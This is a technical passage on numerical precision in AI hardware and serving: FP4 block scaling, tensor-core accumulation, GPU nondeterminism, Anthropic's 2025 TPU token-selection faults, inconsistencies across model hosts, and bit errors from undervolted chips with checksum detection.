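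Smaller blocks don't always help either. Fasoli and colleagues measured how much worse several language models predicted text after quantisation to FP4 with the kind of scale NVFP4 uses. Shrinking the blocks helped at first, but Granite 3.3 8B became worse again at 16 values per block, and two other models did at 8. Llama 2 7B kept improving. In one of Granite's weight matrices, about a quarter of the 16-value blocks had a larger error when split in two.

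This happens because the scale itself is rounded. If a block's largest weight is 0.036, the ideal scale is 0.006. Near zero, the 8-bit scale format has steps of about 0.002, so rounding can change the scale by up to a sixth. Nvidia adds a scale for the whole matrix to move the block scales out of this range. Fasoli and colleagues propose scales with one more exponent bit, which performed about as well without the extra scale.

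### Speed, energy and accuracy in four bits

Nvidia's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) puts the peak rate of four-bit arithmetic at four times that of BF16 on the GB200 and six times on the GB300. These rates are two and three times those of 8-bit floating point (FP8), and four-bit numbers take up about half as much memory as FP8 numbers.

The gains in practice are smaller. Egiazarian and colleagues ran a single layer of a 70-billion-weight model up to 3.6 times faster in four bits than in 16 on a B200, and up to 6 times faster on an RTX 5090, a consumer card. The whole model ran at most 2.2 times faster on the B200 and almost 4 times faster on the RTX 5090. MXFP4 was up to 15% faster than NVFP4 on the B200.

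The energy used to read memory falls in proportion to the number of bits read. An H100 uses 13 joules to fetch 70 billion 16-bit weights. Fetching the same number of weights would take 3.7 joules in NVFP4 and 3.5 in MXFP4, including the scale factors stored with them.

The accuracy loss depends heavily on the format and on how the software rounds. Egiazarian and colleagues quantised both the weights and the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and ran four standard tests:

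| Format and rounding method | School mathematics | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 85.06% | 78.93% |
| FP8, plain rounding | 84.70% | 78.65% |
| NVFP4, plain rounding | 78.39% | 74.73% |
| NVFP4, MR-GPTQ | 80.80% | 75.84% |
| MXFP4, plain rounding | 67.85% | 69.32% |
| MXFP4, MR-GPTQ | 75.70% | 73.65% |

MR-GPTQ, the team's own method, rotates each block and then rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining weights to offset the errors made so far. It recovers almost half of MXFP4's average loss but only about a quarter of NVFP4's. Larger models lose less, and the best of them keep 98% to 99% of their original score. NVFP4's advantage seems to come more from its small blocks and precise scales than from the FP4 values. When the team replaced the FP4 values with four-bit integers in the same blocks, the average with MR-GPTQ rose to 76.66%.

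Nvidia has also trained a model in four bits from the start, which should bring the reference computation closer to the deployed one. The 12-billion-weight model, trained on 10 trillion tokens, scored 62.58% on a test of broad knowledge, and a matching model trained in FP8 scored 62.62%. The four-bit model was almost three points worse at coding, which Nvidia suspects is partly noise in the test. About 16% of the main layers stayed in BF16, because training failed when every layer used four bits. But Nvidia ran all these tests in BF16, so the scores don't measure how accurate the model is when it runs in NVFP4.

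### How a matrix unit adds

For each output value, a matrix unit computes

d = c + p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n

where the p's are products of weights and activations, and c is the running total from the previous step. Under IEEE 754, the general standard for floating-point arithmetic, a processor rounds after every addition. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, explain that the circuits for this would be relatively expensive. Nvidia's units take a shortcut:

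1. Multiply each pair of numbers exactly.
2. Find the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
3. Shift the other numbers to the right until they line up with it.
4. Cut off any bits that no longer fit in the accumulator.
5. Add everything at once.
6. Cut the sum down to FP32.

The accumulator's width determines what disappears in step 4. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found widths of 24 bits on Nvidia's V100, 25 on the A100 and 26 on the H100. One bit of each width is before the binary point, which leaves 23, 24 and 25 fractional bits.

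A small sum makes the difference visible. Let the running total be 1, and add four products of 2⁻²⁵ each. The exact answer is 1 + 2⁻²³, which FP32 can represent. Working through the published models for 16-bit inputs gives these results:

| Chip | Products per step (FP16) | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 4 | Cuts off after 23 fractional bits | 1 |
| Nvidia A100 | 8 | Cuts off after 24 | 1 |
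| Nvidia H100 and B200 | 16 | Cuts off after 25 | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | Adds exactly, rounds once | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| AMD MI210 and MI250 | 4 | Adds in pairs, rounds each time | 1 + 2⁻²³ |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | Adds the products first, then the running total | 1 + 2⁻²³ |

AMD changed its method in each generation, and the oldest of its three designs is the most exact. The MI210 and MI250 also treat very small FP16 inputs, below about 0.00006, as zero. The MI300X cuts off the four small products and returns 1 when the 1 is one of the products rather than the running total.

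On the MI300X, flipping the signs of the inputs can change the magnitude of the result, because the chip rounds the shifted running total down (toward negative infinity) instead of to the nearest value. If the product is 1 and the running total is 0.75 × 2⁻²³, the result is 1, but negating both gives −(1 + 2⁻²³) instead of −1.

These errors are tiny, but Nvidia's units round the final sum towards zero, so the errors from that step accumulate. AMD's units round it to the nearest value, which produces errors in both directions that partly cancel. In simulations of long matrix products from 16-bit inputs, Khattak and colleagues found a larger error for the B200 than for any of the three AMD generations, and the error grew with the length of the sums. They attribute this to the final rounding.

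### The narrow FP8 accumulator of the H100

The H100's native FP8 instruction keeps only 13 fractional bits. Suppose the running total has reached 100. Between 64 and 128, the total can change only in steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078, so the unit drops a product of 0.007. After a thousand such products, the total is still 100 when it should be 107.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this limit in 2024 when it trained its language model DeepSeek-V3 on the H800, a variant of the H100. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the usable precision at about 14 bits and reported a maximum relative error of nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sum out of the matrix unit after every 128 products and added it to a separate FP32 total on the chip's general-purpose cores. In the example above, 128 products of 0.007 make a partial sum of about 0.9. At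 that size, the steps are small enough that each product still changes the sum, and the FP32 total is precise enough to add the 0.9 accurately.

Nvidia has since widened the accumulator. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the B200 keeps 25 fractional bits for FP8 inputs, as many as for 16-bit inputs, which removes the main reason for DeepSeek's workaround. AMD's MI300X keeps 24 fractional bits.

The H100 has a second instruction that accepts FP8 numbers, converts them to FP16 and adds them in the wider FP16 accumulator. Two programs can therefore run the same FP8 model on the same H100 with different precision. To describe the deployed build, a developer has to know which instruction the software uses as well as which chip it runs on.

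### Checking the models against real chips

Researchers worked out these details by feeding chips chosen numbers and studying the results. Khattak and Mikaitis built software models of the matrix units in eleven Nvidia GPUs this way. They then ran each model and its chip on the same random inputs, usually 10 million per setting, and examined every mismatch until none remained.

The random tests exposed behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. On the V100, adding two products of 2⁻²³ to 2.25 gives different answers depending on whether the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 or from 1 × 2.25. In the first case, the unit leaves the product in a form that has room for one more low-order bit. Models without this feature disagreed with the hardware on 9% to 55% of ordinary random inputs.

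*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes three older generations in a form that automated reasoning tools can use, and shows that such details have practical effects. It compares two methods for correcting errors in matrix products and finds that the slower one, which is supposed to be more accurate, can be less accurate on real tensor cores.

How much can we trust a model that has passed 10 million tests? Khattak and colleagues calculate an upper limit on p, the chance that the next random input causes a mismatch. After N tests without an error,

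p ≤ ln(1/ε) / (N + 1)

where ε is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With N at 10 million and ε at one in a million, p is at most about 1.4 in a million. That sounds small, but multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns involves about 4.3 billion sums of 16 products. The limit would still allow around 6,000 mismatches. It also applies only to inputs drawn like the test inputs, and the numbers in a real network have a different distribution. The caution is justified: the MI300X model had passed a million tests in every format when a slightly longer run found another error.

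*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, at least for Nvidia's chips. It reproduced entire matrix products of that size bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Its tests covered FP16, BF16 and FP8 on three Nvidia generations. Khattak and Mikaitis's models also don't cover formats below 8 bits, so the sums for MXFP4 and NVFP4 still lack a comparable check.

In an example from Badash and colleagues, the four products 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001 add up to 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020, but an L40S returned 0. The matrix units probably did not cause the difference, because both teams found that the two chips' units work alike in FP16. In the published model, either unit would cut off both small products and return 0. More likely, the software on the A100 added the numbers in a different order. Knowing the unit's arithmetic is therefore not enough to predict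 the output.

### How often the replies differ

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compares three language models on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The models ran in BF16 and always chose the top-ranked token. Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of problems got replies that differed between at least two of the GPUs. Even on a single GPU, up to 25% of replies changed when the requests in a batch were grouped differently.

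The experimenters had to rule out differences in the prompts. One model's prompt template inserts today's date, so runs on different days had slightly different inputs. Before the team used the same date for every run, this caused up to 38% of the replies to differ and looked just like a hardware effect.

Yuan and colleagues found that a reasoning model's accuracy varied by about 9 points across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the model's replies diverged in BF16, often early on, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On the harder test of 30 problems, the length of replies to the same question had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S.

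Models that don't reason at length write shorter replies, and their results vary less. For two of them, accuracy on the 30 hard problems varied by less than 2 points and reply length by about 100 to 200 tokens.

### Whether the differences are harmless

Many engineers regard this as harmless noise because the numerical errors are far smaller than the loss from four-bit rounding, two differently worded replies can be equally good, and most chatbots choose tokens partly at random anyway.

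For average accuracy, the evidence mostly supports them. The 9-point variation comes from the 30-problem test, and the same model varied by only about 1 point on the 500-problem test. Yuan and colleagues also let the model choose tokens at random and averaged many attempts per problem. With 16 attempts, its accuracy in BF16 varied by 1.7 points across six hardware set-ups. With 64 attempts, it varied by 0.4 points, less than the 0.7 points in FP32. The remaining variation probably comes from the random choice of tokens rather than the arithmetic.

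The argument fails for individual replies. In the comparison of the A100, L40S and H100, the typical change in the margin between the top two tokens was about 0.06 in BF16. Most margins are far larger, with medians between 4 and 19, but about 1% are below 0.1. For small margins, the share of tokens with a margin below x is roughly

P(margin < x) ≈ ρx

with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. A token flips only if the error is larger than the margin and points the right way, which happens about half the time. With ρ at 0.1 and an error of 0.06, the chance is about 0.3% per token. Over a reply of 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one flip is about 95%.

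FP32 arithmetic reduces the typical error between the A100 and the L40S to about 0.00002, and the chance of a flip anywhere in the reply to about 0.1%. The number of flips is proportional to the error, so ten times more precision gives a tenth as many, but no finite precision eliminates them. The experiments didn't test whether such flips can turn a narrow refusal into an answer.

The word "noise" also suggests errors that average out, but Nvidia's final step always rounds towards zero. Tolerating unexplained variation makes it harder to notice real defects, such as the software faults that made Claude select wrong tokens on Google's TPUs in 2025.

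Badash and colleagues raise a further objection, about audits that check whether a company serves the model it advertises or has swapped in a cheaper one. If hardware running the advertised model can produce slightly different numbers, the auditor has to accept some deviation, and a dishonest company could hide changes within that tolerance. Nobody has shown that a tolerance wide enough for these differences is narrow enough to stop this. Badash and colleagues propose instead to reproduce the GPU's arithmetic exactly on an ordinary processor, so that the auditor can demand identical bits.

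### What identical replies cost

Running everything in FP32 is the simplest way to make replies more consistent, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, but the multiplication still reads a 32-bit copy of every weight, so it loses BF16's saving in memory traffic. The order of addition also varies between chips, and a few replies still differ.

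A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on the GPU. Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of how many other requests share the chip. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published such kernels for BF16 in 2025. They make matrix multiplication about 20% slower, and different GPU models can still produce different results because the kernels use the matrix units.

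LLM-42 slows down only the requests that need repeatable output. It generates text with the normal fast kernels, but for those requests it also regularly checks the result with a fixed-order calculation and rolls back if the two disagree. This method, too, works only within one type of GPU.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents ReproFuse, a system that also works across GPU types. It fixes the order of addition for each matrix size and doesn't use the matrix units. The general-purpose cores do the sums in standard FP32 arithmetic, which gives the same bits on every chip that follows IEEE 754. The cores load the weights from memory as 16-bit numbers and then convert them to FP32.

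In tests on the A100, L40S and H100, the main layers gave identical bits every time. Across all the models and tests, one reply differed, though its final answer was the same. The change came from a single token among 381,426 on a set of school mathematics problems. The top two candidates for that token were exactly tied on the H100, and the difference arose in the attention step, which ReproFuse doesn't control.

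ReproFuse runs 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, but it doesn't use tensor cores, which on some calculations are at least ten times faster than a GPU's general-purpose cores. The loss is smaller when a model generates text for a few users, because the chip then spends much of its time waiting for weights. Even then, most layers ran more slowly on the H100 than on the L40S, which has faster general-purpose FP32 arithmetic. ReproFuse also keeps its weights in 16 bits, so it moves almost four times as much data as NVFP4 would. Its developers have matched results only across Nvidia's chips, and they say that getting identical output on chips from different makers is an open problem.

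## Claude on Google's TPUs: the token-selection faults of 2025

Anthropic runs its language model Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims to give users equally good answers on all of them. In August and September 2025, some Claude models on TPUs occasionally excluded the most probable next token from the candidates. The fault was in the software that chooses a token after the model computes the probabilities; the model's weights had not changed. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic that September, traces the fault to mixed precision, a fast approximate algorithm and a patch that had hidden a defect for eight months.

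### Choosing a token across many chips

Claude gives each possible next token a probability and then picks one at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. On its own, this method would occasionally pick nonsense from the many improbable tokens. Top-p sampling prevents this by ranking the tokens, adding up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches p, and discarding the rest. Anthropic typically sets p at 0.99 or 0.999. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.095, 0.004 and 0.001 and p is 0.99, the total passes p at the third token, so the last two are discarded. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

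Ranking the tokens is expensive. Anthropic spreads each model over tens of chips or more, which have to exchange data before anything can sort the full list. AI chips are also much slower at comparing numbers than at multiplying matrices. Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, list 274 trillion matrix operations per second for Google's TPU v4, but only 4.3 trillion operations of other kinds. They calculate how many other operations a program can afford for each score it computes before they hold up the matrix unit:

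C ≤ 2Dγ / π

Here D is the length of the vectors that the chip multiplies to get a score, π is the rate for matrix operations and γ is the rate for other operations. When D is 128, the limit is 4 on a TPU v4 and 16 on Nvidia's A100. Chern and colleagues conclude that no general exact method of finding the largest scores fits within this limit.

Their alternative is approximate top-k, which finds most of the k largest values in a list. It divides the list into L bins, keeps only the largest value in each bin and sorts the survivors. If the values fall into bins at random, the expected share of the true top k that it finds is about

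((L − 1) / L)^(k − 1)

With 1,000 bins and k at 50, the formula gives 95%, which is also the default target in JAX, Google's numerical software. This figure is slightly too low because the formula counts both top values as lost when two share a bin, although the larger one survives.

The largest value in the whole list is also the largest in its bin, so a correct approximate top-k never drops the most probable token. It can drop the second most probable, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 in this example. Anthropic used the method because it was much faster and its errors should hardly have affected the answers.

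### Two precisions, two top tokens

In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The models computed probabilities in BF16, but the part of a TPU that handles work other than matrix multiplication is built for 32-bit numbers. XLA, the compiler that translates programs into TPU instructions, can save time by leaving some results in 32 bits instead of rounding them to BF16. The xla_allow_excess_precision setting permits this, and Google's *debug options flags* turn it on by default.

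Extra precision sounds harmless, but here only some of the operations had it. A simplified example shows how that can make a token disappear:

| Token | Probability in 32 bits | Probability in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4012 | 0.4004 |
| B | 0.4008 | 0.4004 |
| C | 0.1500 | 0.1504 |

BF16 numbers of this size are 1/512 apart, so A and B round to the same value. Suppose one operation ranks the tokens in 32 bits and gets A, B, C. Another looks for the top token in BF16, finds a tie and returns B. If the program takes its first candidate from the BF16 search and the others from the 32-bit ranking, its list is B, B, C, which omits A even though each operation worked correctly.

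Losing A does little damage here because B is almost as probable, but a cut-off can do more. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.7510, which BF16 rounds to 0.75. If one operation sets the cut-off at 0.7510 and a second keeps only tokens whose BF16 value reaches it, the second operation discards the top token. A mismatch between two steps of a program can therefore remove the top token however large its lead, whereas ordinary rounding changes the choice only when the margin is small.

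Anthropic's engineers patched the temperature-zero case. In August 2025 they reproduced the mismatch in a small program and found that the compiler was working as designed. They then rewrote the token-selection code to remove the mismatch and deployed it on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates). They also took out the December patch because they thought they had fixed the root cause.

### The defect under the patch

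The patch had also been hiding a defect in approximate top-k. The version compiled for TPUs sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token, which the algorithm as designed never does. The errors occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. They also depended on which operations ran before and after and on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

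The engineers' test program gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs), so testing only on CPUs would have missed the fault. The *tf.approx_top_k* documentation for TensorFlow, another Google library, describes the operation as optimised only for TPUs, so CPUs probably run different code.

Two other faults overlapped with this one:

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate top-k on TPUs | Haiku 3.5 (confirmed) | 25 or 26 August to 4 September |
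| | Opus 3 (likely) | Until 12 September |
| | Sonnet 4 (possible, but Anthropic couldn't reproduce it) | Unknown |
| Wrong characters on TPUs | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 25 to 28 August |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic began deploying the fix on 4 September |

The wrong characters came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in a program. Anthropic doesn't explain the mechanism further, so we can't tell whether rounding played any part. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) attributes these characters to the dropped tokens, but Anthropic treats the two problems as separate faults.

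The best-known figure from the incident, 16%, measures a routing error, not an arithmetic one. In the worst hour, on 31 August, Anthropic's routing software sent that share of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. They were ordinary short requests, but the servers were set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. The share had been 0.8% until a routine change to load balancing on 29 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic published no comparable figures for the two TPU faults, which did not affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms.

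### Why the tests missed it, and what changed

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried the new software on a small group of servers. None of this caught the degradation that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from a single bad token and can still reach the right answer. The evaluations were also noisy, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules made the faults harder to reproduce by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

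Some programmers blamed a lack of simpler tests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who noted on the forum Hacker News that the published test for the compiler fault only printed its output and didn't check it. A test that the most likely token always survives would be easy to write, but it might well have passed if it ran top-k on its own, because the fault appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations.

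Checking individual tokens in real output is more promising. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, replay a finished reply through a trusted copy of the model. Many serving programs choose tokens by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest sum. If the checker uses the same random seed, it gets the same noise and can calculate

d = (logit + T × noise of the checker's token) − (logit + T × noise of the delivered token)

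where T is the temperature. If the tokens match, d is zero. Honest set-ups agreed on more than 98% of tokens, and where they differed, d was usually small. The team then simulated a fault that ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32. For a model with 8 billion weights, the average d revealed both versions. For a larger model, it missed the milder version when the team pooled results from different GPUs. An average that counted only the most extreme 0.01% of scores found it reliably in batches of 10,000 tokens. A benchmark that marks only final answers throws this information away.

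Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with the exact operation after its engineers found that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow. It also moved more of the token selection to 32 bits. Anthropic calls the efficiency loss minor but gives no figure. The exact operation may admit slightly different tokens near the cut-off, so some users may need to adjust their value of p. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

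### One model, many hosts

OpenAI had a similar but milder problem. In October 2025 it investigated complaints about Codex, its programming tool, and tested the model on each type of hardware it used. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI then removed, but gives no cause. Codex also switched languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, much as Claude had. The switching came from a bug in software that restricts which tokens the model may choose, not from the chips.

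Many more differences come from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for any company to run. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of 29 hosting companies offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Users don't always choose the host, because some services pass each request to one of several. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie) shows that setting the temperature to zero doesn't make results from these services reproducible.

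Such differences are not new: *Model Equality Testing* (2024) found that 11 of 31 commercial Llama services deviated from Meta's published weights. They can also be large. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b 32 times at each host on a 30-problem mathematics test. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, gives the median scores and the causes known at the time:

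| Host | 15 August | 20 August | Known or likely cause of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | Not stated |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | Old software ignored the setting for how long to reason |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | Not stated |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed | Sells heavily compressed models |

Cerebras and Groq use chips they designed themselves, yet both eventually matched the best GPU hosts. Azure's gap closed after a software fix. Apart from the compressed model, the table has little evidence that the chips caused the gaps.

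A controlled experiment supports this. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same 16-bit weights on the same type of GPU with six different serving programs. On school mathematics, one DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Most of the gap came from hidden defaults in Ollama, which inserted an extra start token into the prompt and penalised the model for repeating words. The repetition penalty hurts step-by-step calculation, and removing only that penalty raised the score by 11.7 points.

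Numerical differences had smaller effects, with no consistent direction. One that resembles the Claude fault is how programs choose between tokens with identical logits. The reference program picks the lower-numbered one, while a program called LMDeploy runs a parallel top-k, so its choice depends on timing. Making LMDeploy follow the reference rule lowered the DeepSeek model's score on a science test by 3.5 points, or seven questions out of 198.

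The share of adversarial prompts that got the DeepSeek model to give a harmful answer also differed between serving programs, by 8.9 percentage points. Pape and colleagues didn't trace the cause, so it may be the hidden defaults rather than rounding.

Outsiders can more easily detect that a host's output deviates than find out why. Karvonen and colleagues compared about 500,000 tokens from each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with their own BF16 copy of the model. Groq came close to the BF16 copy, and SiliconFlow matched an 8-bit version, as it advertised. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic deviated more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their deviation.

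Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, tested six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model by sending 12 short prompts to each of them many times. They compared the share q of replies that began with each token with its probability p at DeepSeek's own service, using

D = Σ q × ln(q / p)

D is zero if the two match. After a correction for chance, DeepSeek's own service scored about zero and the six hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57. A host that splits 75 to 25 between two tokens where DeepSeek splits evenly would score 0.13. Margins typically change by about 0.06 between Nvidia GPUs, which would turn an even split into 51.5 to 48.5 and score less than 0.001. Rounding of that size can't explain the hosts' scores. The remaining explanations are shorter number formats, different settings or another version of the model.

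These deviations had little detectable relation to scores on a science test. The host with the most extreme deviations passed 82.6% of the shortest programming tasks but only 13.6% of the longest. Wu and colleagues suggest that long tasks give a rare bad stretch more chances to cause a failure. The evidence for this is weak, since long tasks tend to be harder on any host and the gap between this host and the comparison host did not grow steadily with task length.

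Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, also tests hosts on long outputs. In 2026 it found widespread differences between hosts and traced many of the wrong scores to incorrect sampling settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the test suite it released in response. The suite first checks that a host enforces the right settings. It also includes a mathematics test with very long answers, because short benchmarks can miss memory faults and damage from quantisation. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

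## Chips run below their safe voltage

Designers can save more energy by lowering a chip's supply voltage until some circuits make mistakes. In the cases so far, the circuits worked as designed, and the deviations came from number formats, rounding and software. Researchers have proposed several accelerators that run at these low voltages, along with networks that tolerate many small errors. A few large errors in a sensitive layer can still ruin a language model's output. Most of this evidence comes from simulations. The best data on real chips that compute wrong results concerns unintended defects.

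### Why a lower voltage saves energy and causes errors

When a wire in a chip switches from 0 to 1, the power supply charges it, and when it switches back, the charge drains away. The energy this takes is the charge times the voltage. The charge is itself proportional to the voltage, so the energy grows with the voltage squared. The power a chip spends on switching, its dynamic power, is

P = α C V² f

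Here C is the capacitance of the circuits (the charge they hold per volt), V is the voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the share of the circuits that switch in each clock cycle. Lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.75 volts at the same clock speed cuts switching power by 31%, because (0.75 / 0.9)² is 0.69.

Transistors also switch more slowly at lower voltages. Signals have to get through a chain of transistors before the next tick of the clock, so manufacturers set the voltage high enough for the slowest chain. They add a margin because transistors vary from chip to chip, slow down with age and react to temperature and electrical noise. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (Maras, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 2-nanometre accelerator that runs at up to 2.1 gigahertz at 0.7 volts. At 0.5 volts it reaches 1.3 gigahertz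 with typical transistors, but only 1 gigahertz if the designer allows for the worst expected variation.

Without the margin, two kinds of circuit fail. Weak memory cells lose the bit they hold, and long calculations miss the clock. Addition shows why the highest bits tend to go wrong first:

01111111 + 00000001 = 10000000

When an adder computes 127 + 1 = 128, the carry starts at the lowest bit and has to pass through all the others before the top bit can change. If the clock ticks just before the carry reaches the top bit, the lower bits have turned to 0 but the top bit hasn't turned to 1, so the chip reads 0 instead of 128. Real adders use shortcuts, but their top bits still depend on the longest chains. In simulations by Maras and colleagues, almost all errors with typical transistors fell in the top seven bits of a 24-bit accumulator. With the worst variation, errors started as low as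 the 12th bit.

The position of a wrong bit determines how much damage it does. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, quantise weights to signed integers over a range centred on zero. If 8-bit weights run from −1.27 to 1.27, neighbouring levels are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.50 is the integer 50:

| | Bits | Integer | Weight |
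|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 00110010 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest bit flipped | 00110011 | 51 | 0.51 |
| Highest bit flipped | 10110010 | −78 | −0.78 |

In the usual format for signed 8-bit integers, the top bit counts as −128. Flipping it moves the weight by 1.28, which is 128 times as far as flipping the lowest bit. Rounding to the nearest level moves the weight by at most 0.005.

### Training networks to expect bit errors

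Stutz and colleagues used measurements from 32 memory arrays made in a 14-nanometre process. Below the lowest error-free voltage, the bit error rate rose exponentially as the voltage fell. If a network tolerates a bit error rate of 1%, the memory can use about 30% less energy. At that rate, 7.7% of 8-bit weights have at least one wrong bit.

Ordinary error correction can't cope with so many errors, because the common codes repair only one wrong bit per word. In a 64-bit word, the chance of two or more is

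1 − 0.99⁶⁴ − 64 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶³ ≈ 13.5%

Unlike the part of analogue noise that changes with every reading, these errors mostly stay in the same cells. Cells that fail at one voltage also tend to fail at lower ones. Earlier researchers had therefore mapped the weak cells of a particular chip and trained a network around them. Stutz and colleagues showed that such a network copes badly with another chip or another voltage. They introduced training on random errors instead, which repeats these steps:

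1. Quantise the current weights.
2. Flip each bit with a probability of, say, 1%.
3. Run training images through the damaged network and calculate how the weights should change.
4. Apply the changes to the undamaged floating-point weights.

The errors differ each time, so the network learns not to depend on any particular bit. During training, the team also clipped all weights to a narrow range, such as −0.1 to 0.1. Training still rewards large gaps between the logits, and small weights can produce large gaps only if many of them contribute. This redundancy makes each weight less important.

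On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method saved about 20% of the memory energy with 8-bit weights and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. With 4-bit weights, it saved 30% and lost less than 2.5 points. A follow-up, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021), reduced these losses to 0.8 and 2 points and extended the method to errors in inputs and activations. The error rates came from real memory, but the networks ran in software that inserted the errors.

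Even when average losses are low, a developer who tests one chip learns little about how another will handle a borderline input. Each chip has its own weak cells, so two chips of the same type run slightly different networks.

Deliberate errors are also far more harmful than random ones. In the follow-up, an attacker who chose which bits to flip needed at most 320 flips to push the error rate above 90%, which is no better than guessing. Training against such attacks reduced the error rate to 26%.

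### Catching errors with checksums

A chip can also check its own multiplications. Suppose it multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8):

1. Add up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15.
2. Multiply A by these two sums: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
3. Multiply A by B as usual, which gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
4. Add up each row of the result, which gives 41 and 93.
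5. Compare the sums from steps 2 and 4.

If a flipped bit turns the 22 into 54, the first row adds up to 73 instead of 41. The mismatch shows which row is wrong and that the error is 32. A second checksum over the columns would identify the column, so the chip could subtract the 32 without repeating anything. The general rule is

(AB)1 = A(B1)

where 1 stands for a column of ones. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns takes n³ multiplications, and the check adds only n² more. For n = 4,096 that is 0.02%. Running everything twice, the principle behind redundant accelerators for satellites, at least doubles the energy.

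The check misses errors that cancel within a row. It is also less reliable in floating point, because the two values it compares round differently even on a healthy chip. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, flipped single bits in BF16 matrices and found that ordinary rounding differences hid the resulting errors. When they took the sums directly from the 32-bit accumulators, before the results were converted to BF16, they could clearly distinguish the errors from rounding differences. Their system repeats any suspicious calculation and reports a fault only if the two results differ by at least one bit. It slowed language model training by 0.86%.

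### Language models and their sensitive layers

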